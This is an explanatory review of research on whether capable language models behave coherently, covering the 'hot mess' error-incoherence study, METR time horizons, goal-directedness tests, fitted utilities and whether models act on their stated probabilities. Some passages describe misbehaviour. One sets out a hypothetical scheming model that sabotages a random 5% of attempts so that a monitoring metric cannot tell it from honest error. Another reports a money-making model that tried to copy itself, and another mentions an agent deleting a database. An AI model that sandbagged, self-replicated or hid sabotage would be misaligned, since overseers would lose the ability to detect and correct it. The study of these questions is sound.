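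Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. All of them reasoned at length before answering. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), real software bugs (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective.

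Each model answered each question at least 30 times, unless the researchers specified otherwise. For GPQA and MMLU, it answered three times with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. The frontier models could assign a probability to every option to indicate uncertainty, so the main multiple-choice results used a version of the split based on the log penalty. Squared error gave similar results.

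The researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and coding tasks by how many actions the model took. The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with length in every case. On an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every try.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence. To check, the researchers split the tries at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer tries had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. The arithmetic of pass-or-fail tests links higher error-incoherence to fewer failures, so it can't easily explain this result.

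Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models did better on MMLU questions of every difficulty, and performance improved fastest on the hardest. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the rise as noisy.

In a separate experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They learned from the program's correct steps, but in the test each network had to continue from wherever its own previous step had left it. Making the networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance. The networks apparently learned where to go before they learned to follow a long path without wandering.

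Averaging several tries reduced the inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias is 0.02 and variance is 0.08, averaging eight tries cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.8 to about 0.33. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4.

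So a scaffold that combines several answers can be much more consistent than the model inside it. This works for exam questions, but once an agent has deleted a database, sampling more actions can't undo the deletion.

The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended. They make an important exception for badly chosen training objectives. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more reliably, and bias will come to account for most of its error.

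### Inconsistent errors and inconsistent preferences

Error-incoherence is a different property from instrumental incoherence. A chess player who always wants to win has stable preferences, but her errors would have high variance if she blundered in a different way in every game. Conversely, a broken program that answers B to every question has an error-incoherence of 0 but no preferences.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, makes this criticism at length. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, but its total error is so small that it might be extremely effective at its task. He also disputes the results on model size. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

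In the comments on the post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another reply defended the paper's conclusions, noting that two of the three settings showed a clear link between intelligence and inconsistent errors. But one of these was the experiment with small networks. The other was a survey in which some people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. The third setting, which compared actual language models, gave mixed results.

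According to the same reply, a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That holds for a schemer that does the same thing every time. But suppose a model wants to slow down a project without getting caught, so it sabotages a random 5% of its attempts at each task. On a pass-or-fail measure, its error-incoherence would be 0.95, although all its failures would serve the same goal. The measure can't distinguish this model from one that makes honest mistakes at the same rate on each task.

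A better defence of the researchers is that many copies of a model are less likely to work towards the same bad outcome if their unintended behaviour varies from copy to copy and from day to day. This is some reassurance about accidental goals, as long as the variation is real and not a strategy.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the difference between longer and shorter tries may come more from the questions than from the models. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can support several. Longer tries would then end in more varied answers whatever model produced them.

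*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes that models often lose track of the goal as their context grows. They may also fail to look up information they need, or have it and still choose badly. The post predicts that losing track of the goal causes most of the measured inconsistency. It suggests testing this by repeating the goal just before the model decides and checking whether the failure disappears, but it reports no results. If the prediction is right, much of the inconsistency comes from poor memory, which engineers could fix without changing what the model is trying to do.

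### How long agents can keep going

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and agents have since become much better at completing long tasks. METR measures this with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months in METR's original chart, an eightfold increase each year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with tasks that would take humans far longer (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

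As a rough illustration, suppose each hour's worth of human work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. A model with a one-hour horizon then has a 50% chance of ruining the task in each of those hours, compared with about 5.6% for a model with a 12-hour horizon. The second model could still make mistakes much more often than that, provided it noticed and corrected most of them.

The horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those human times, as large as the typical difference between individual people,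 would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour estimate could then become anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

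Models also do worse on tasks for which nobody can write an automatic test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, although the newest models came much closer to the required standard than those of a year earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

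One would expect these gaps if much of the persistence comes from rewards for checkable results. They make METR's horizons a poor guide to how long an agent can work on an arbitrary project. But the rapid improvement on METR's tasks is still hard to reconcile with the idea that smarter models become generally less able to pursue a goal.

Time-horizon results don't contradict the measurements of error-incoherence, because a time horizon depends on how often a model succeeds, while error-incoherence describes the failures that remain. In the Qwen3 results, failures on easy tasks became more consistent as the models got larger. As models improve, tasks that used to be long and hard become easy, so the most erratic failures may move to longer tasks. Someone could test this by repeating the 30-try experiment with the models of late 2026.

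### Measuring goal-directedness directly

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't fully use the skill it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate these two causes. The researchers gave models goals that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. They estimated each model's ability from smaller subtasks, then compared that estimate with its performance on the full task.

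For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from blocks whose heights it can measure only roughly. The subtasks show that it can average repeated measurements and stack blocks. If it measures each block once and builds a tower shorter than its skills would allow, it has not fully pursued the goal.

The team tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and distinct from its performance. Prompts that urged the models to try harder made only a moderate difference, and most models did not fully use their abilities. Goal-directedness is closer to instrumental efficiency than error-incoherence is, because it measures how well a model serves a goal, given what it can do. But the researchers supplied the goals, so a high score would show that a model pursues the goals it is given, not that it has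 goals of its own.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compares models trained directly on outcomes, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human approval. It tests the hypothesis that outcome training makes models more likely to adopt intermediate goals that nobody asked for. In one early experiment, a model tasked with making money tried to copy itself.

Human approval is also a reward, but a rater usually judges a single answer soon after reading it, and may dislike an alarming plan even if it would work. An automatic check of the final result would reward the same plan if it worked. The hypothesis is therefore plausible, but comparing finished commercial models can't isolate the cause, because the models also differ in size, data and much of their other training. A cleaner experiment would start with one pretrained model, train one copy on outcomes and another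 on approval, and give both the same tasks.

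## Whether models' preferences become more coherent with capability

In the goal-directedness tests, researchers gave the models goals. Researchers can also ask a model to choose between outcomes without giving it a goal, then check whether its choices fit a single utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. In 2026, other researchers varied the test in several ways and got mixed results.

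Here "prefers" means only that a model picks one option more often than another. A model could do this consistently just because it has learned how people usually answer. So for each test we should ask whether a good predictor of human answers would pass it without having any goals.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Models often favour an option because of whether it is listed first or second, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

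They then gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. To predict a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, one divides the gap between their average utilities by their combined spread:

$$z=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

The fitted probability that the model picks outcome 1 is $\Phi(z)$, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1.5, the kayak has 0.5, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then pick the fall in poverty with probability $\Phi(1)$, or about 84%. If the fitted numbers also predict choices the researchers left out of the fit, a single ranking explains the model's answers well.

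Another test is whether a model's preferences form cycles, such as choosing a kayak over a horse, a horse over $10, and $10 over a kayak. An agent with preferences like these is open to a money pump. There are eight ways to make three pairwise choices like these, and two are cycles, so a model that chose at random each time would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

Now suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, and its choice on each of the three pairs independently matches this ranking 90% of the time. Its choices form a cycle if they depart from the ranking only on A and C, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. They also form a cycle if they depart from it on both of the other pairs but not on A and C, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The total is 9%. In general, if each choice matches the ranking with probability $p$, the chance of a cycle is $p(1-p)$.

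Mazeika and colleagues found that preference cycles became rarer as models did better on a test of general knowledge. In the largest models the rate fell below 1%, which is about what one would expect if each preference held 99% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models.

A predictor of human answers would pass both tests, because it only has to learn how people usually rank the options. Nearly everyone, for example, would rather see poverty fall than receive a kayak. Cycles can also become rarer without any change in that ranking if models become more decisive, as larger models did. Suppose 70% of people agree with the ranking on each pair. A model that gives each answer as often as people do will produce a cycle among three options 21% of the time, while a model that always gives the majority's answer will produce none.

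More capable models also agreed more with one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because companies train them on overlapping data, which fits the idea that the models learned a ranking from human writing. But few people would endorse some of the fitted values. GPT-4o's choices, for instance, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. So the models can't simply be forecasting what a typical person would say.

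The results on gambles also complicate the explanation. According to expected-utility theory, the utility of a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should be halfway between the utilities of the two amounts. Larger models came closer to this. Many people violate the theory, for example when one of the options is a guaranteed $1 million, so a model that accurately predicted their answers would fit the theory less well. But post-training may favour a character who is careful with probabilities, and a model that predicted that character's answers would fit the theory well.

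### Choices that the model has to carry out

Stating a preference has no consequences, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two pieces of work and start on the one they picked. One set of work contained 200 questions, most of them from Quora, and another contained 180 professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of work from many occupations.

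On the Quora set, more capable models tended to produce fewer cycles. The correlation was −0.67, where −1 is a perfect straight-line decline and 0 is no linear trend.

Some cycles come from position bias. Wang and colleagues put the options in a random order, so a model that always chose the first one would produce cycles 25% of the time, as if it were choosing by coin toss. Llama 3.3 70B came close to this on GDPval, where it favoured the first task by odds of 257 to 1. The researchers repeated the analysis without the models that would choose one position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive. On Quora, the correlation weakened slightly to −0.60 among the 14 remaining models. On GDPval, it was only −0.25 among 13 models, and a correlation at least that strong would arise 42% of the time if there were no trend.

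Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable if the question is whether somebody could exploit the model. But the filtered results are better evidence of whether a model has acquired a stable ranking of tasks, since a model can lose the habit of picking the first option without acquiring one. The filtered results cover only 13 models, however, so they could easily miss a modest trend on GDPval.

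The models had fairly similar preferences. They avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. They also chose the shorter of two tasks more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't easily explain this aversion to tedium, since companies want models to do tedious work. But people dislike tedious work, so a model could have picked up the aversion from human writing. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no pretrained models to compare with the finished ones.

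### Changes that should make no difference

A stable preference should stay the same when the question is reworded. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions after long passages of code. The utilities they fitted for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. A predictor of human answers would also give consistent answers if it understood the questions, unless the wording suggested a different kind of respondent, as in Dragonevskiy's example of formal and informal texts.

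*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between relevant and irrelevant features. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The models had to answer immediately with a single token.

All the models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse on both counts. Their choices among three portfolios were consistent in 86% to 100% of the cases that tested for cycles. The researchers averaged over both orders of the options before calculating these scores, so position bias could not lower them.

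But when the two portfolios were identical, seven of the models gave one label more than 99% of the probability on average. Adding a third portfolio worse than both also changed the odds between the original two. Buchanan and Foster scored the stability of these odds from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change. Average scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 would mean the odds had changed by a factor of about 15. A model that favoured portfolio A by 1,000 to 1 would still favour it by about 65 to 1 after such a change, but odds of 4 to 1 for A could become almost 4 to 1 against it. The models' rankings are therefore fairly stable except where two options are nearly equal.

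More capable models did not do better on this measure. GPT-4o scored 0.30 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.50, both well below the small Llama model's score. Llama's score is probably inflated, though, because its probabilities respond weakly to everything. An extra percentage point of return changed its log-odds only about a fortieth as much as it changed Gemma 4's.

All 12 models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. According to their fitted utilities, Qwen 3 14B would prefer a portfolio with a 12% return and a 40% standard deviation to one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, while Ministral 3 8B would prefer the safer one. The researchers could also train an open-weight model to have a chosen level of risk aversion. A predictor could reproduce any of these attitudes by imitating an investor who is equally cautious. People's choices also depend on how the options are presented,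 so we can't tell from a model's sensitivity to irrelevant features whether it is imitating them.

### Making an outcome better or worse

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences generalize when the content of a choice changes. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. A summary from their laboratory, MINT, gives the example of a person who is happy for ten minutes, with versions ranging from faint contentment to the most intense happiness the person has ever felt.

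The researchers compared every version with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each. A model that chooses ten minutes of ordinary happiness over saving an alligator's life should also choose ten minutes of intense happiness over saving it. But according to MINT, GLM-4.5 was less likely to choose the fourth version than the third, and less likely to choose the seventh than the sixth.

When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. But when they compared each version with a fixed alternative, their chance of choosing the outcome rose or stayed level with each improvement in only 59.5% of cases. In the other cases, a model might choose a better version over a worse one, the worse version over the alternative, and the alternative over the better version.

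This test is strict because a single dip fails a series. Seven versions give six steps, and if each step had an independent 8% chance of a dip, 61% of the series would pass. So the average result corresponds to about one dip in every twelve steps, which is far from random.

The test can also be too lenient, because a model passes if its choice never changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its choices showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58% of cases, compared with 77% for the average model. Some of its success may therefore come from cases in which improving the outcome didn't affect its choices.

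Size did not have a consistent effect, as the scores for models tested with and without reasoning show:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. This is clearly true of the GPT-5.4 models, where the smallest with reasoning beat the largest without it. In the other three, reasoning helped only a little or made the score worse.

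These results are compatible with the very low rate of cycles that Mazeika's team found. Most of their 500 outcomes are very different, so a rough ranking is enough to avoid most cycles. Neighbouring versions of one outcome differ only slightly, so small inconsistencies are more likely to reverse their order.

The one pretrained model in the study, GLM-4.5 before post-training, scored only 10.1%. Its choices still depended on how good the outcome was, since the version's position helped predict held-out choices for 99% of the outcomes. MINT takes this as strong support for the view that a pretrained model contains many possible characters and that post-training selects among them. The comparison is suggestive, but it involves a single model, and the researchers scored that model from its probabilities, which may reveal small dips that other models' "A" or "B" answers would hide.

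A predictor would pass if it consistently predicted the answers of one sensible person, but fail if it imagined a different person for each question. Ajayi and colleagues similarly suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, because scores were lowest on religion and personal freedom and highest on protecting life and species. However, only one of the 100 outcomes was categorized under religion, three under personal freedom and four under protecting life and species. A higher score could also mean that post-training has produced a better-defined character, which would not show whether the model wants anything.

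### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

People usually work harder for things they want more. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the same is true of seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among government policies and among ways of saving the lives of people or animals. On average, these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

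The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. The researchers had three other language models judge the two pieces of writing without telling them what the sponsor had offered.

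With ties excluded, the writing for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger differences in utility didn't produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

The models could do better work, and the judges could recognize it. When the researchers kept the offer the same but added a plea for maximum effort, the writing won 76.8% of the time. When they told a model it was "world-class" instead of "skilled", its writing won 61.2% of the time. With harmful offers, the writing won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

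A model that didn't believe the sponsor's offer would have no reason to work harder, even if it cared about the outcome. The poor work on entries with harmful offers shows that models don't ignore what the prompt says about consequences. But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, so the poor work could be a learned reaction that doesn't depend on believing the offer.

Mazeika's team had found a closer connection between utilities and behaviour. They asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But this only shows that two kinds of answer agree, as they also would in a predictor of human answers. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their refusals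 and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

A predictor of human answers has no reason to translate a passage better because success would save a thousand lives. But it might still do so if it were predicting the work of a translator who cared about those lives. The effect of the plea for effort could have a similar explanation, since writing that follows such a plea may tend to be better. So even a model that passed this test might not have goals of its own.

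Its failure is more informative, because it shows that a model can rank outcomes very consistently without that ranking affecting how well the model writes. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of the cost, so we don't know whether the connection appears as models improve.

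## Whether models act on the probabilities they report

Researchers can ask a model how likely an event is and what to do about it, then check whether the two answers are consistent. This is the most direct test of whether a model's choices follow from its predictions, because both answers come from the same model. Savage's theorem derives a person's probabilities from her choices, but in these experiments researchers ask for the probability separately, usually in a fresh conversation so that the model cannot copy its earlier answer.

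### The 20% threshold

Suppose a fruit grower has to decide each evening whether to protect an orchard from frost. Protecting it on a night without frost costs 1, and leaving it unprotected on a frosty night costs 4. If the probability of frost is $p$, protecting the orchard has an expected cost of $1-p$ and doing nothing has an expected cost of $4p$, so the grower should act above 20%, like the cautious walker with her umbrella. In general, the threshold is

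$$\tau=\frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}}{c_{\text{false alarm}}+c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a model reports a 30% chance of frost and recommends doing nothing, its recommendation has an expected loss of 1.2, when another option would have had an expected loss of 0.7. A model that does this regularly is failing to base its choices on its forecasts, however good the forecasts are.

A single mismatch between the probability a model reports and the choice it makes is compatible with several explanations. The reported probability may not be the belief behind the choice. The model may follow preferences other than the stated costs, such as a strong preference for avoiding false alarms. Or it may fail to apply the rule that makes 30% high enough to act on.

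### Bets and guesses that ignore the forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first asked each model how likely an event was, then showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 60% should bet that it will happen. No model bet on the side its own forecast implied more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than not.

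Most of the models could apply the rule correctly in the simple case of a fair coin. Their bets also weren't random, since each model mostly bet on the same side whether it was told to maximize expected winnings or the expected logarithm of its wealth. The market's price is evidence, so a model might reasonably have revised its forecast after seeing it, but one that moved only part of the way from 70% towards 60% should still have bet on the same side.

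The models were more consistent when a user told them an answer was wrong. A consistent model should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means it always does, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models decline to answer difficult questions. A correct answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. Yet models almost never declined, even when the penalty was 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67% when penalties were 10 or more, but its decisions fitted the rule only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding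 made almost no difference.

The researchers also used separate code to apply the rule to each model's stated confidence. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But declining every question would have scored 0, so the improvement doesn't show that the stated confidence was much use for choosing which questions to answer. The experiment is better evidence that the models ignored the penalties.

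### Whether the report is the belief behind the choice

If a reported probability reflects all the information a model has about whether a patient is ill, also knowing the model's diagnosis should not help predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of disease for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses the disease in half of them. If 40% of those it diagnosed are ill and only 20% of the others are, its decisions used information that its reports left out.

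Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for this pattern in GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models judged cases of heart disease and diabetes, and of fever and crying in children. They could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. A model can pass the test with any preferences that depend only on the decision and the true diagnosis, so an unusual dislike of false alarms can't explain a failure.

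All 16 combinations of model and task failed, but the failures were small for the stronger models. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, knowing the model's decision as well as its reported probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average, compared with 15% for Llama. Rounding might explain part of these reductions, because a model that reports 30% for anything between 25% and 35% leaves out information that could still affect its decision.

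The researchers also tested whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama's choices on the fever cases clearly violated even a weaker version of the condition. Models that did well on these tests didn't necessarily report coherent probabilities, so coherence and acting on one's forecasts seem to be separate properties.

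Asking for the forecast and the decision in separate conversations can itself create a mismatch between them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each round of reasoning. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities. A model might therefore report 30% in one conversation and act on 15% in another.

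Some of the apparent incoherence in models' beliefs may also come from poor measurement. Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements, then the rest, and compared the change in the probability of diabetes with what Bayes' rule required. The typical gap ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But they inferred these probabilities from how strongly each model favoured "T" or "F" as its next token. Across their experiments, this method had an average calibration error of 0.43, compared with 0.13 for probabilities that models stated in words.

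Even if a model's actions closely matched the probabilities it reported, those probabilities might not have guided the actions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used a two-stage test in which models could decline to answer. If the conclusion in its title is right, a model's stated confidence may partly describe how settled its choice already is.

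### Whether the model has other costs in mind

A grower who hates false alarms might sensibly do nothing about a 30% chance of frost. If she acts only above 40%, she treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than four times. Researchers can similarly infer from a model's choices how bad it treats a miss compared with a false alarm, much as Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to choices between outcomes.

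Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated the costs of a false alarm, a miss and a deferral that best explained each model's choices, given its reported probabilities. They used the same four models and medical conditions as in their earlier study. The expected-cost rule predicted 61% to 82% of the decisions with these estimated costs, but only 24% to 60% with the costs the models said they would use. So a model can look less coherent than it is because an observer assumes the wrong costs, and asking the model is not a reliable way to find the right ones.

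The researchers then told the models which costs to use. The implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but some moved too little or too far. GPT-5's implied costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The costs fitted to the new choices predicted the resulting change in performance much better (a correlation of 0.91) than the costs in the instructions did (0.56). This is good evidence for the preference explanation, because it suggests the models were following a mixture of the user's priorities and other priorities.

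Reminding a model of its own forecast also had a large effect. When the researchers put GPT-5's earlier probability in the prompt, the share of its high-reasoning decisions that the rule predicted rose from 75% to 100%. But the reminder also changed the implied costs, and models became less inclined to defer. The 100% therefore means that GPT-5's choices perfectly fitted some set of costs, which may not be the set a doctor would want.

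### Whether the model applies the rule

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, separated what a model observes, believes and does. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games against opponents with hidden cards, roles or strategies. They asked the models about the hidden facts and trained simple linear formulas, called *probes*, to estimate the same facts from the models' internal activity. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' statements.

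In the simplest game, the opponent repeatedly chooses A or B with fixed probabilities, and the prompt lists the payoffs. Suppose the model gets 5 for choosing A, whatever the opponent does. If it chooses B, it gets 10 when the opponent chooses A and 2 otherwise. The model should choose B if it thinks the opponent chooses A more than 37.5% of the time. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the probe's estimate than it did with its actual choices. Llama's choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

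Part of the problem was a bias towards the option labelled A. When A was the better choice, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was better, they gave B a much lower probability. When the researchers rearranged the labels, the models still favoured whichever option was labelled A. This could be called a preference for the letter A, but not for any outcome in the game.

The researchers trained the probes to find the right answer, so the probes don't necessarily show what the models believe. In this game, a similar formula applied directly to the moves listed in the prompt did nearly as well as the probes. But the finding doesn't depend on the probes, because the models also failed to make good use of the estimates they stated in words.

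Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set both the stakes and the correct probability, which made it easier to find the source of a bad decision. They gave models a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features, built so that the frequencies implied an exact probability for a new case. The models reported their estimate of that probability and, separately, made decisions with nine thresholds from 10% to 90%.

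The researchers then split the avoidable cost of each decision into two parts. *Belief loss* is the extra cost of doing what the reported probability implies instead of what the correct one implies. The *optimization residual* is the further cost of what the model actually did. If the correct probability of frost is 30%, the grower's costs give these results:

| Reported probability | Decision | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total |
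|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Protect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | Do nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30% | Do nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 15% | Protect | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the reported probability is too low but the decision is right, so the model may have based the decision on a different belief.

When the tables had at most one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no mistakes that increased its loss at any threshold. Neither did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning. When the tables had five features, most of the loss for models like these came from inaccurate beliefs. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large optimization residuals even in the simplest cases.

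To explain such residuals, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for a decision. With medium reasoning, it reliably made the right choice, so its remaining residuals in the main test probably came from acting on a different belief from the one it reported. Without reasoning, it made the right choice only 87% to 90% of the time, which suggests it sometimes failed to apply the rule. Unstated preferences could produce similar errors, but the model followed the stated costs when it could reason.

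Each of the three explanations seems to be right about some models. Yamin and colleagues' first study shows that reports leave out information, and their second shows that models act on costs other than the ones they state or are given. Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of a failure to apply the rule. The bets in Pal and colleagues' experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the experiment did not fix what the models believed when they bet.

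### Capability, reasoning and training

The gap narrows as models improve. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases from each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and predicting the results of survey experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case and tested whether a single hidden degree of belief could explain the answers.

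For the most capable models, a belief estimated from some of a model's answers correctly ranked its other answers in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. In the best models, a single reported probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

A model can be predictable without following instructions, for example by always using a threshold of 40% when the user has asked for 20%. Smolin and Wilder therefore presented the same choice in different ways. They told the model to act if the probability was at least 20%, offered a bet that would win four points or lose one, or said that a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm. All three imply a threshold of 20%. Weaker models used different thresholds for different versions, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. These differences largely disappeared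 in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds the researchers specified. As in the goal-directedness tests, though, the researchers supplied the priorities.

These results are much more favourable than those of Pal and Wang's teams, partly because many of the models are newer. The tasks also differ. Models learn to guess from tests that give no credit for "I don't know", but they have no comparable incentive to give a particular answer about kidney screening. Better models can still fail when a decision gets harder. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap when choosing between two actions, but the gap reopened with three.

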